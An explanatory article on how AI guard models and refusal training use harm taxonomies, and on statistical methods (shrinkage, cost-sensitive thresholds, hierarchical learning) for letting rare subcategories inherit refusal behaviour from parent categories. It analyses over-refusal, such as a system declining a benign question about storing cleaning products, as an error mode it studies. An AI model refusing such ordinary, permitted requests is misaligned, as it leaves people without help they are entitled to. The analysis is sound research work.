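# Sharing safety behavior across fine-grained harm categories when data is sparse

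## Harm taxonomies and the shortage of examples in rare subcategories

A harm taxonomy is a tree of harm categories that AI developers use to sort the requests a model might have to decline. A few broad parent categories, such as violence, fraud or dangerous chemicals, each divide into narrower subcategories. Some subcategories have thousands of labelled examples, while others have a few dozen or fewer. When examples are that scarce, a system needs another source of information, and the closest one is the parent category. Inheritance means applying what developers learned or decided for a parent category to its subcategory. Too little inheritance leaves the system relying on a handful of examples, while too much makes it treat a narrow class of requests like the rest of the parent category, so it may refuse them too often or not often enough.

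### Who uses harm taxonomies, and how large they are

Many taxonomies come from work on guard models. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a user's prompt or a model's response as safe or unsafe, often with a category, so that an application can block it, log it or send it for review. Taxonomies also organise refusal training, in which developers teach the language model itself to decline harmful requests. BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset with 14 risk areas, is used for both refusal training and evaluation, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a list of 26 taxonomies.

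Test sets have the same structure, and they can have very few examples per category. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) uses the HEx-PHI test set, which has 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories, or 30 per category if they are evenly spread. *HarmProfile* (2026) studies leading models across 15 categories and 57 subcategories, and *Shieldstral* (2026) scores guard models on 12 broad classes, 26 subcategories and 52 narrower ones.

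Training taxonomies vary far more in size. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from Nvidia, has 12 top-level categories and 9 finer ones, which are not subdivisions of the 12. Annotators could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words, and the team later sorted those descriptions into the 9 finer categories, which it calls sparse. *SingGuard* (2026), a guard model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 8 dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 risk types. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests about images into 15 categories and 55 subcategories. *Opir* (2026) has 854 labels at its third level.

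*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) has the finest taxonomy here, with 46 written policies (17 of them for harmless content) and 2,940 subcategories. Its 1,259,451 records average about 430 per subcategory, but they include harmless as well as harmful prompts and are spread across 46 languages.

Averages hide the shortage of examples in rare subcategories. Wang and colleagues publish a count for every subcategory. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) do the same for 14 categories in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, a small guard model for Russian and English. They have no parent categories but match their categories to the broader headings of MLCommons, an industry benchmarking consortium.

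| Source | Category | Broader heading | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Copyright infringement | Violation of personal property | 33,041 |
| Wang and colleagues | Biological and chemical harms | Security threats | 9,636 |
| Wang and colleagues | Drug-related crimes | Illegal activities | 3,565 |
| Wang and colleagues | Financial fraud | Fraud or deceptive action | 521 |
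| Wang and colleagues | Illegal drugs | Erosion of trust in public information | 297 |
| Oblakov and colleagues | Offensive language | Hate | 6,981 |
| Oblakov and colleagues | Discrimination | Hate | 2,672 |
| Oblakov and colleagues | Religion | Hate | 1,202 |
| Oblakov and colleagues | Nazi propaganda | Hate | 31 |

The largest subcategory in SafeAtlas-VL has 111 times as many requests as the smallest. In the Russian corpus, Nazi propaganda has 31 rows, while the other three categories under "hate" together have about 350 times as many. A classifier that relies on the parent category "hate" to handle Nazi propaganda is in effect relying on offensive language. Only 18.2% of the unsafe training rows carry one of the 14 categories, and nearly all the rest have no category label.

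### Why some subcategories stay sparse

Some kinds of harmful request are rare, and developers who label a random sample of real traffic spend most of their effort on harmless text. OpenAI had this problem when it built the moderation classifier described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). Its team labelled some production text at random, but also sampled text that the current model scored above a threshold for a given category. This finds more examples of categories the model already recognises. It probably helps much less with a subcategory the model misses, because those examples score low and this method would not select them.

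Even a team with good access to real traffic may find few unsafe examples for each narrow category. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained 46,742 real user prompts from institutions' live systems for *CHILLGuard*, a Chinese guard model with 5 broad and 31 narrow categories. They kept 3,697 in their dataset and used the rest as seeds for rewriting. Of the prompts they kept, 597 were unsafe, an average of about 19 per narrow category.

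Some categories lack examples partly because the material is illegal to hold. Possessing sexual abuse images of children is a crime in most countries, with narrow exceptions at best, so an ordinary developer cannot fix that shortage by collecting more. Examples can also be scarce where the law generally allows people to keep them, as it does with text about self-harm. When Ghosh and colleagues analysed the topics in WildGuardMix, a widely used moderation dataset, they found both child sexual abuse and suicide and self-harm poorly represented. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) cites emotional distress and severe psychological trauma among people who label disturbing content as one reason adequate datasets do not exist.

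Labelling can also require expertise. It may take a chemist to judge whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone do harm. Yu and colleagues used more than five experts with doctorates in cybersecurity, computational linguistics and legal compliance to write the labelling standard, then left most of the labelling to a vote among language models. Labels from non-specialists are noisy, and the 12 annotators behind Aegis2.0 agreed only about 74% of the time. Random errors largely average out in a category with thousands of examples, but two wrong labels in a category of twelve affect a sixth of the data.

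The usual remedy is synthetic data. *SingGuard* describes public safety data as long-tailed, meaning that a few categories hold most of the examples, and fills the gaps by using language models to expand small sets of seed examples. Yu and colleagues go further by keeping their 31 categories roughly equal in size. This balances the number of examples but not necessarily the strength of the evidence, since only 343 of the 131,891 unsafe prompts in their training set are original prompts from the live systems. *HaloGuard 1.0*, itself built on synthetic prompts, warns that freely generated text tends to be clean and uniform, which inflates apparent accuracy and leaves a gap between the training data and real users. A generator also works from a description of the category, and if that description came from the parent category, the new examples carry the parent's assumptions.

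### A running example: household chemistry

Suppose a developer has a parent category called "dangerous chemicals". One of its rare subcategories is dangerous household chemistry: requests about cleaning products and other ordinary goods that can injure people through misuse. The rest of the parent has 4,000 labelled prompts, mostly about poisons and weapons, and the right response to 3,600 of them is to decline. Household chemistry has twelve, and the right response to four of them is to decline. (The numbers are invented.)

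Over-refusal means declining a request that the system should have answered. For example, someone asks which cleaning products to store apart under the sink, and the system declines because the question is about dangerous chemicals. This question is a borderline-benign prompt, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one in topic or wording. Under-refusal means answering a request that the system should have declined, such as one from a person who wants to use cleaning products to make a neighbour ill.

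There are three ways to use the twelve prompts:

- **Complete pooling** treats all subcategories of a parent as one. The twelve vanish among 4,012, and the system acts as though it should decline about 90% of household questions.
- **No pooling** learns each subcategory from its own examples alone. The estimate drops to a third, but with only twelve prompts a 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 61%.
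- **Partial pooling** combines the subcategory's own data with its parent's, weighted by how much data it has and how much siblings differ. The estimate lands somewhere between a third and 90%, and statisticians call the pull towards the parent's figure shrinkage. They have formulas for how strong it should be.

A single share is a crude summary. A real detector classifies each prompt by its wording, so it can make both errors within one subcategory. One trained mostly on laboratory and weapons vocabulary might refuse the question about the sink because of its topic and allow the question about the neighbour because it sounds domestic. Lowering the refusal rate for all household chemistry would help with the first question but not the second.

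To prepare a guard model for borderline cases, *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs every harmful subcategory with a benign one that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. In their tests, Oblakov and colleagues pair drugs with pharmacology, and fascism with the history of fascism. Without such pairs, a developer may not notice that a subcategory has inherited too much refusal behavior, because a test set of only harmful prompts cannot reveal over-refusal.

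### What a subcategory can inherit

"Following the parent" can mean at least four different things, and a developer can choose differently for each.

One thing categories can share is the detector's learned parameters, the numbers inside the classifier that training adjusts. Some sharing is hard to avoid in a neural guard model, since one network usually handles every category. The sharing can be extensive. Wang and colleagues train their guard to predict only the 15 parent categories, and they use the 55 subcategories to find images and record where they came from. The guard of Oblakov and colleagues predicts only safe or unsafe. For household chemistry, the hope is that signs of malicious intent look similar across all chemical requests, so that training on 4,000 prompts about other substances also improves detection in this subcategory.

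Two subcategories can share every parameter and still have different refusal thresholds, if the developer wants to decline household questions only at a higher risk score. Oblakov and colleagues use one fixed threshold, equivalent to a score of 0.5, for everything. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a guard model from Alibaba with 9 dimensions and 28 categories, instead outputs a category with a confidence score, and the operator decides what to block. But the operator needs examples to tune a threshold, and there are only twelve for household chemistry.

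The treatment of doubtful labels can also set a threshold implicitly. Annotators for Aegis2.0 could mark a doubtful case "Needs Caution", and this was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 samples that people labelled. Developers can count all of these as safe, which makes the guard permissive, or as unsafe, which makes it defensive. Ghosh and colleagues counted them as safe in every category, although the scheme doesn't require doubtful chemistry and doubtful profanity to be treated alike.

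A subcategory can also inherit the form of the reply from its parent. Ghosh and colleagues generated 5,200 refusals in several styles, including flat refusals, offers of other help, explanations of the possible consequences and educational answers. A flat refusal may suit a request about chemical weapons, but it could be the worst choice for household chemistry, because the person asking may already have had an accident and need to know to leave the room and call for help. So a system might be right to apply the parent's decision to withhold instructions but still need a different reply for the subcategory.

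Finally, the parent's written definition can forbid too much. A rule against "information about dangerous substances" also forbids repeating the warning on a bottle of bleach. The definitions that Ghosh and colleagues wrote for medical advice avoid this by listing what a model should not do (give a personal diagnosis) next to what it can do (give general information about conditions). Some newer guard models let the operator supply such rules at run time. *SingGuard* trains for this by editing a rule, for instance adding an exemption, and relabeling the same content from unsafe to safe, although accuracy under changing rules reaches only about 74%. An exemption for safety questions about household products would take one sentence and no new examples, so the definition looks like the easiest of the four to separate from the parent, provided the detector follows it.

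### Siblings that need different treatment

Taxonomies mostly group harms by topic or by law, so sibling categories can differ in which requests deserve an answer. Those differences make it harder to share safety behavior between them.

OpenAI's moderation scheme, as Ai2 lists it, places sexual content involving minors under the parent category "sexual". Ghosh and colleagues separate the two, partly because they expect customers to want such categories moderated separately. The separation also seems right when subcategories inherit thresholds from their parents. A service might allow a lot of adult sexual content but none involving minors, so applying the parent's threshold to the rare subcategory would lead to under-refusal. For household chemistry, inheritance would lead to over-refusal, because the parent category is stricter than the subcategory needs. A general preference for caution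 therefore cannot settle how closely a subcategory should follow its parent.

Grouping harms by law produces odder categories. Yu and colleagues derive their taxonomy from Chinese regulations and the civil code, and its first broad category, violations of core socialist values, contains the promotion of terrorism, pornography and the spreading of false information. A false claim often calls for a correction, unlike a request for terrorist propaganda, though the two may well belong together for a regulator. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme "encodes one deployment policy" and that, in areas such as politics and religion, what counts as unsafe is a product decision.

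Category boundaries also differ between datasets. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines nine datasets that use different names for similar violations. It reduces their labels to 19 categories, then to 15 by merging those that often occur together, such as hate speech and discrimination. Categories that often occur together probably share vocabulary, so a detector could probably share parameters between them, but their borderline cases may still need different answers. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which describes a guard model from the games company Roblox, instead keeps each dataset's own categories and definitions.

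A prompt may have more than one parent category. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, annotators placed a question about shipping a bomb under both illegal weapons and criminal planning. In *Opir*, a question about household chemicals could plausibly go under biological, medical and environmental harm, under regulated goods and advice, under self-harm, or under the branch for safe and benign content. If the person asking seems to be in distress, placing the question under self-harm suggests a supportive reply with a route to help, while placing it under a chemicalsparent suggests a refusal.

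Assigning each item to only one subcategory can create a shortage. Wang and colleagues assign every image to its best-matching subcategory and then generate requests from it. Their taxonomy puts "illegal drugs", with 297 requests, under misinformation and "drug-related crimes", with 3,565, under illegal activities. Some of the missing examples of illegal drugs are probably in "drug-related crimes".

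## Statistical theory: how far a rare subcategory should follow its parent

A partially pooled estimate for household chemistry should fall between the subcategory's own rate of one third and its parent's 90%. How close it should be to each depends on how noisy the rate from its twelve prompts is and how much subcategories of the same parent tend to differ.

### The weight on the parent

Let θ be the true share of a subcategory's prompts that are harmful, and let y be the share among its n labelled examples. If a single label has variance σ², then y has variance σ²/n. Let μ be the average of the true shares across the parent's subcategories, and τ² the variance of those shares around μ. A partially pooled estimate puts a weight w on the parent:

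estimate = w·μ + (1 − w)·y

Its expected squared error has two parts. Moving towards the parent adds w²τ², because μ typically misses θ by about τ. Noise in the examples adds (1 − w)²σ²/n. A larger w increases the first part and reduces the second, and setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the best compromise:

w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + τ²)

*James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* describes this kind of ratio as noise divided by the sum of signal and noise, where the signal is the real variation between members of the group. The derivation only requires the sampling error to be unrelated to how far the subcategory lies from its parent, so the distributions don't have to be normal.

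With no examples, σ²/n is infinite, w is 1, and the subcategory follows its parent entirely. As n grows, w falls toward zero and the estimate relies more on the subcategory's own data. If all siblings are identical, τ² is zero and w stays at 1 however many examples there are, which is complete pooling. As the differences between siblings grow without limit, w goes to zero, which is no pooling. A developer who chooses complete pooling or no pooling therefore makes a strong assumption about how much siblings differ, perhaps without noticing.

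Multiplying the top and bottom by n/τ² gives a simpler form, w = m/(m + n), with m = σ²/τ². The parent then counts as m extra examples and outweighs the subcategory's own data until the subcategory has m examples.

For a yes/no label, the variance is θ(1 − θ), which averages μ(1 − μ) − τ² across siblings. With μ = 0.9, as in the household example, the twelve prompts lead to very different estimates depending on τ:

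| Standard deviation between siblings (τ) | Examples the parent is worth (m) | Weight on the parent | Estimated harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35 | 74% | 76% |
| 0.10 | 8 | 40% | 56% |
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 9% | 39% |

In the formula, μ is the average over subcategories, with each counted once. Using the share over all the parent's prompts instead can give a quite different value, because one large subcategory may supply most of those prompts, as offensive language does for "hate" in the Russian corpus.

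When subcategories have different numbers of examples, each gets its own weight on the parent average. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied such weights to infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest raw rate was 29% above what the city's age distribution predicted, but it had a standard error of 30 points. With a weight of 0.88 on the common average, the estimate fell to 3.5% above. The second-highest rate was 21% above with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. Likewise, the subcategory with the highest raw rate in a harm taxonomy may rank first only because it has few examples and its rate is noisy.

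Ernst (2018), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds*, compared the three kinds of pooling on 115 software projects, predicting how heavily each file depends on other code. The typical error was 1.099 with complete pooling, 0.630 with no pooling and 0.523 with partial pooling. Most of partial pooling's advantage over no pooling came from small projects, and in one of them the error fell from 1.23 to 0.91. Ernst mentions no held-out files, so the errors were probably measured on the data used to fit the models, which is weaker evidence than a test on new files.

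### Estimating how much siblings differ

The formula treats τ² as known, but developers have to estimate it. The variance of the siblings' observed shares includes both real differences and sampling noise, so the usual method subtracts the noise. This works well with many groups. In *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of these methods in economics, Hull and Kolesár (2026) use test scores from 172 combinations of elementary school and grade in one North Carolina district. Their estimates of how much each combination raises scores have a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052, and much of the variation remains after they subtract the noise.

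Harm taxonomies have far fewer siblings per parent. The 55 subcategories of SafeAtlas-VL sit under 15 parents, fewer than four each on average, and SingGuard has about three risk types per category. If a parent had three subcategories, each with unlimited examples, and their true shares followed a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for τ would still run from about half the observed standard deviation to more than six times it. With eight siblings, it would run from about two thirds to twice. Collecting more prompts cannot narrow these intervals, which are wide because there are so few siblings.

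Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, illustrates this with the effects of coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test, in eight schools. The Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution for τ chosen before seeing the data. With all eight schools, a flat prior on τ worked well, and the analysis mostly supported values below 20 points. With only three schools, the same prior allowed unrealistically large values, and overestimating τ leads to too little shrinkage. Another common default, an inverse-gamma distribution concentrated near zero, pulls the schools too close together, and the data cannot correct this because they can never rule out that τ is zero.

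For household chemistry, the first default would make the system rely on twelve prompts, and the second would make it nearly copy the parent. A setting in the statistical software could therefore determine how the system treats the subcategory.

When there are few groups, Gelman recommends a weakly informative prior, which makes absurd values unlikely without trying to express everything an expert knows. In the three-school case, a prior that mildly penalized values far above 25 points removed most of the unrealistic tail. Gelman also analyses an agricultural-style experiment with nine separate variances, several of them poorly measured, and gets much more precise estimates by treating them as a group. A developer could do the same with a taxonomy by pooling information across 15 parents about how much their subcategories vary. This approach instead assumes that the parents are broadly alike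 in how varied their subcategories are, but it draws on 15 parents rather than three or four siblings.

An analyst can also use a range of priors instead of choosing one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) do this when pooling test results in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, and get a range of answers. For household chemistry, the values of τ in the table give estimates from 39% to 76%. That range is too wide to settle whether most such requests are harmful, but it accurately reflects what twelve prompts and a parent category can establish.

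### Lower total error, and the member that loses

Pooling can reduce total error even when nobody knows how the true values are distributed. As Morris and Lysy (2012) recount, Charles Stein showed that sample means are not the best estimates of three or more independent normal means if the aim is to keep the sum of squared errors low. Stein and Willard James then found a specific rule that has lower expected total error than the sample means, whatever the true means are.

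The simplest version has k observations, each with noise of variance 1, and an initial guess for each mean. The rule moves every observation a fraction (k − 2)/S of the way towards its guess, where S is the sum of squared distances between the observations and the guesses. Worse guesses make S larger and the fraction smaller, so the rule barely moves the observations when the guesses are bad.

Efron and Morris show how this relates to partial pooling. If the true means vary around the guesses with variance τ², then (k − 2)/S equals 1/(1 + τ²) on average, and this is the weight w when the noise is 1. So the James–Stein rule is partial pooling with the weight estimated from the data. Unpooled means have an expected total error of k. The rule's error is at most

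k − (k − 2)² / (k − 2 + D)

where D is the sum of squared distances between the true means and the guesses. This is always below k, and falls to 2 if every guess is right.

A developer would normally use the siblings' own average as the guess. That uses up some information, so the constant becomes k − 3. With three subcategories the fraction is zero, and the rule does no pooling. The rule also assumes equal, normally distributed noise. That assumption is far from true when a parent has thousands of examples in one subcategory and twelve in another, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

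Efron and Morris tried the rule on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats in 1970 to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. The rule gave the group average a weight of 0.79. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the pooled estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, was one of the three players whose estimates pooling made worse. He started at .400 and finished the season at .346, but pooling put him at .290. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the total error across players. When k means are pooled, the expected error for any one of them can be up to about k/4 times what it would be without pooling. For 18 players, the worst case is 4.6 times.

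The same algebra shows when a given subcategory loses. If its true share lies a distance d from the parent's average, its expected squared error under partial pooling is w²d² + (1 − w)²σ²/n. This exceeds the unpooled error σ²/n whenever

d² > σ²/n + 2τ²

With twelve examples, τ = 0.1 and the siblings' average σ² of 0.08, the break-even distance is about 16 percentage points. Under a parent at 90%, a subcategory with a true share below about 74% would be estimated more accurately from its own data alone. If household chemistry's true share is a third, its expected squared error is about three times as large with pooling as without.

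Minimizing total error is a questionable goal for safety because better estimates for several mild subcategories can offset a worse estimate for a severe one. Few developers would knowingly accept that trade. Hull and Kolesár recommend shrinkage for decisions about many units at once, such as identifying a district's weakest schools, but they write that someone estimating the effect of one particular teacher can use ordinary regression. A developer who worries about one subcategory above all others is in much the same position as that second person.

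#### Limiting the pull

Efron and Morris's remedy, a limited-translation rule, follows the James–Stein estimate as closely as possible without moving any observation by more than a set number of standard deviations. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations, Clemente's estimate rose from .290 to .351, very close to his actual .346. The worst-case error for a single player dropped from 4.60 to 1.52 times the unpooled error, and the rule kept 80% of the expected reduction in error.

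However, the rule applies equally to unusual players and unlucky ones. Thurman Munson began at .178 and hit .316 over the rest of the season. Full pooling had raised his estimate to .244, but the limit held it at .218, which made the largest error in the group even larger. In a sparse subcategory, a surprising share may be real or may come from two bad labels, and the limit keeps the estimate close to it in either case. The limit makes most sense when there is reason to believe the surprising result, as Efron and Morris had from Clemente's earlier seasons.

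Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, extend the rule to cases where each member has several measurements. Their estimate is a weighted average of the pooled and unpooled estimates, and the weight shifts towards the unpooled one past a chosen distance from the group mean. This limit makes the expected squared error for one member level off, where it would otherwise grow with the square of the member's distance from the mean. In their worked example, the limit gives up 10% of the average reduction in error from pooling.

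A more recent paper, *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022), applies the same idea to whole models. Its method fits a separate model for each task and adds a penalty proportional to the model's distance from a shared centre. This penalty's pull has a maximum, whereas a penalty on the squared distance would pull harder the further away a task lay. Tasks that look alike merge completely, while an outlier stays near its own data and has little influence on the centre. In the simple case of estimating means, Duan and Wang prove that an outlier's error is at most a constant multiple of the usual worst-case error without pooling.

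That constant matters when data are scarce. For four siblings with twelve examples each, the theorem's recommended limit is at least 4.5 times the standard deviation of one label. With a label variance of 0.08, this allows a shift of about 1.27 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1, so the proven setting would not restrain pooling for household chemistry at all. A smaller limit might work well, but the developer would have to choose it some other way.

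### From an estimate to a refusal

An estimated share of 56% is not yet a decision. Suppose the chance that a request is harmful is p, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of over-refusal, and answering has an expected cost of p times the cost of under-refusal. Refusing is cheaper when p exceeds

t = cost of over-refusal / (cost of over-refusal + cost of under-refusal)

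Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold for classifiers in general. If the two errors are equally bad, t is 0.5. If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, t is 0.1, and the system should refuse some requests that are probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

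Only the ratio of the losses matters, but it can vary between sibling subcategories. Refusing someone who has just had an accident with cleaning products does more harm than refusing a student's question about nerve agents, so household chemistry would need a higher refusal threshold than its parent even if both had the same share of harmful requests.

A real system also reads the request, but the inherited share still affects its decision. Bayes' rule multiplies the subcategory's odds of harm by how many times more often the request's wording appears in harmful requests than in harmless ones. The parent's share of 90% gives odds of 9 to 1, while household chemistry's own share of one third gives 1 to 2. If one third is right, a system that inherits the parent's share starts with odds 18 times too high, and the wording has to be 18 times stronger evidence of harmlessness to produce the same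 decision.

Labelled data can mislead in a similar way even without pooling. Developers often search for harmful examples, so a third of the labelled prompts may be harmful when only one live request in thirty is. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a classifier's probabilities for this difference. It assumes that harmful live requests resemble the harmful labelled examples, and that harmless requests resemble the harmless ones. With these rates, a request that scores 50% on the labelled data has only about a 6% chance of being harmful in live traffic. A system that refuses requests above a 10% threshold would refuse this one without the correction and answer it with the correction.

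### How long an inherited mistake lasts

To see how pooling and the threshold interact, consider a system that knows only a request's subcategory, and so refuses all of its requests or none. The parent's share μ counts as m examples. The subcategory has n examples of its own, and a share θ of them is harmful, exactly as expected. The estimate is then

(mμ + nθ) / (m + n)

Setting this equal to t and solving for n gives the number of examples at which the decision flips:

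n = m(μ − t) / (t − θ)

The answer is yes only if the parent's share μ and the subcategory's share θ lie on opposite sides of the threshold t. Until n examples have accumulated, inheritance then causes over-refusal if the parent is above the threshold, and under-refusal if the parent is below it. When both shares lie on the same side, inheritance gives the right decision even if μ is far from θ.

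These are the results with m = 20:

| Parent's share (μ) | True share (θ) | Threshold (t) | Effect of inheritance | Examples until the decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | over-refusal | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | under-refusal | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | none: refusing is right | never flips |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | a tie, then correct refusal | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | over-refusal | 280 |

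Under-refusal lasts longer than over-refusal in the first two rows because the parent starts further from the threshold and the subcategory's true share is closer to it. Each new example therefore does less to move the estimate across the threshold.

With the threshold lowered to 0.1, the system refuses every request in the third row, although four out of five are harmless. This is the better policy if answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Objecting to this result means objecting to that ratio or to a system that doesn't read the request.

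Real over-refusal also becomes much harder to correct. A subcategory in which only 5% of requests are harmful needs 280 examples before the system starts answering, and one with no harmful requests needs 140. A developer who combines a strict threshold with heavy reliance on the parent may never collect that many for a rare subcategory.

The formula uses expected counts, but real samples vary. In the first row, a system with ten examples refuses even if all ten are harmless, since the estimate is still 16/30, or 53%. With twenty examples, it refuses roughly half the time. With thirty, sampling variation still causes over-refusal about 6% of the time.

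The waiting time is proportional to m, so errors in τ matter here too. In the household example with t = 0.5, a true share of a third and τ = 0.1, the parent counts as much as 8 examples, and the system starts answering at the twentieth prompt. It has only twelve, so it over-refuses. With τ = 0.2 it would have answered from the third prompt on, and with τ = 0.05 it would keep refusing until it had about 84.

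The first two rows of the table are also more unusual than they look. If the siblings' shares follow a beta distribution, the usual choice for proportions, a parent with μ = 0.8 and m = 20 implies a standard deviation between siblings of about 0.09. Only about one subcategory in 450 would then have a true share below 0.5, and a share of 0.2 would be almost seven standard deviations from the average. A developer who keeps finding such subcategories has probably set m too high or pooled subcategories that did not belong together.

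### When siblings are not interchangeable

Pooling towards a common average treats siblings as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes them. Exchangeable siblings can still differ a great deal, as long as nobody could have predicted which ones would be high or low. Clemente was not exchangeable with the other batters in 1970, because his earlier seasons already set him apart.

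Partial pooling typically assumes that sibling categories are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known before seeing the data distinguishes them. Harm taxonomies often violate this assumption. For example, a developer already knows how sexual content involving minors and household chemistry differ from their sibling categories, and can therefore predict the direction of the pooling error.

Subcategories with few examples may differ systematically from their parent. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) studies estimates, for small areas across the United States, of how well children from poor families do as adults. Areas with few poor families have noisy estimates, but poor children from those areas also tend to do better. Standard shrinkage pulls these areas' estimates most strongly towards an average that is too low for them. For a few of the measures,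 choosing areas by the shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing by the raw ones.

Chen instead shrinks each estimate towards the average for areas with similar precision. In simulations based on the same data, this method achieved more than 90% of the possible reduction in error for all 15 measures. Conventional shrinkage achieved 70% on average, and as little as 40% for some measures. Hull and Kolesár also find a link between precision and school effects in the middle schools they study. Once they allow for it, more elaborate methods add little.

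Rare harm categories could well have the same problem. Some are rare because the material is illegal to hold, and these are probably more dangerous than their siblings. Others are rare because a taxonomy's designers added a mild fringe topic for completeness. The formula puts the most weight on the parent in both cases, since both kinds have few examples. Chen could learn the direction of the effect from thousands of areas, but a developer with four sibling categories would have to rely on judgment about why each one is sparse.

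The model can account for known differences between subcategories. Suppose experts give each subcategory a severity score s, and the model predicts its harmful share as a + b·s instead of using one average for all siblings. Each subcategory's estimate then shrinks towards its own prediction, and τ² covers only the differences that severity leaves unexplained. If the prediction for household chemistry is 50% and counts as 20 examples, its twelve prompts bring the estimate to 44%. With the parent's 90% and the same weight, the estimate would be 69%. If wrongly refusing and wrongly answering are equally bad, using the severity score changes the decision from refusing to answering.

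Estimating a and b from so few siblings is difficult. Gelman notes that a model with added predictors may need more than three groups, or else informative priors. Reducing severity to a yes/no label doesn't remove the problem. *Nonparametric empirical Bayes biomarker imputation and estimation* (2023) points out that a yes/no variable splits the data and leaves two priors to estimate, each from fewer observations, so ignoring the variable may be better when the groups are small. A parent with four subcategories might have only two for each prior. Estimating the effect of severity once across the whole taxonomy looks more practical, although severity might not mean the same thing for fraud as for chemicals.

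The threshold can also account for severity, instead of the estimate. If 5% of requests in each of two subcategories are harmful, but a wrong answer does far more damage in one, the estimates should be equal and the more dangerous subcategory should have a lower threshold. This works only if annotators label whether a request is harmful. If they label whether the system should refuse it, they may have already considered severity, and lowering the threshold would count it twice and cause over-refusal.

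## Learning theory: when a subcategory should get its own classifier

Partial pooling can average a subcategory's rate of harm with its parent's, but classifiers that read each request are harder to combine. The simplest approach is to choose between the parent's classifier and a separate one for household chemistry. The parent's classifier was trained on thousands of prompts, mostly about other substances, while the separate one would have only twelve prompts to train on, all of them relevant.

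### One predictor for many groups

Multi-group learning is the branch of learning theory that deals with whether a subcategory should get its own classifier. The goal is a single predictor that does nearly as well on every group as the best predictor for that group. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Deng and Hsu, 2024) studies the case where the groups form a tree, as harm categories do.

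Let H be a set of candidate classifiers and G the set of groups. Let L(f | g) be the average loss of a predictor f on group g, where each loss lies between 0 (right) and 1 (as wrong as possible). The learner has to find an f for which

L(f | g) − (the lowest L(h | g) of any h in H) ≤ a small error allowance for g

in every group at once. Suppose H contains just two rules, one that declines all questions about mixing substances and one that answers them. The first may be best for dangerous chemicals as a whole and the second for household chemistry, where many people ask what they should not mix. Neither rule suits both groups, so the final predictor must be free to switch between them.

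The standard is relative. If every candidate does badly on household chemistry, a predictor can meet the standard and still do badly.

### How MGL-Tree chooses

Deng and Hsu's algorithm, MGL-Tree, works down the tree:

1. It trains one classifier on all the data and assigns it to the root.
2. It visits the groups in breadth-first order, one level at a time, so that it settles every parent before that parent's children.
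3. At each group, it trains a classifier on that group's examples alone. It then compares this classifier's error on those examples with the error of the one the group would inherit.
4. If the group's own classifier wins by at least a margin ε, the group adopts it. Otherwise the group keeps its parent's current classifier, which may itself come from higher up.
5. For a new request, it follows the tree down to the narrowest group that contains the request and uses that group's classifier.

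The margin is needed because step 3 tests the new classifier on its own training data. A flexible classifier can fit twelve household prompts perfectly, including any wrong labels, while a parent classifier that declines everything gets eight of them wrong. Without a margin, the new classifier would nearly always be chosen over the parent.

Giving household chemistry its own classifier reduces training error inside that subcategory and changes no decisions outside it, so training error cannot rise in any of the broader groups handled earlier. Deng and Hsu prove that, with a suitable margin, the final predictor's loss on every group is very likely to be within 2ε of the best candidate's loss on that group.

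The alternative is to train a separate classifier for every leaf (a group at the bottom of the tree). Deng and Hsu show that this can loosen the error bound for the larger groups. If a parent consists of 50 equally common leaves, each classifier sees a fiftieth of the parent's data, and the bound on the parent's error is about seven times what it would be with all the data together. MGL-Tree's bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For a rare leaf, however, the bound for separate training is no worse than MGL-Tree's. The theorem therefore doesn't show that inheritance helps a rare subcategory, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

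#### The census tests

Deng and Hsu tested the algorithm on twelve US Census datasets, to predict whether people earn over $50,000, have a job or have public health insurance. Nine datasets cover California, New York or Florida, and three combine 18 states. One of the trees splits people by race, then sex, then age, which gives 54 groups, 36 of them leaves.

On held-out data, MGL-Tree consistently matched or beat both a single classifier for everyone and a separate classifier for each group. On almost all groups it also did at least as well as Prepend, an earlier method that builds a list of exceptions without using the tree.

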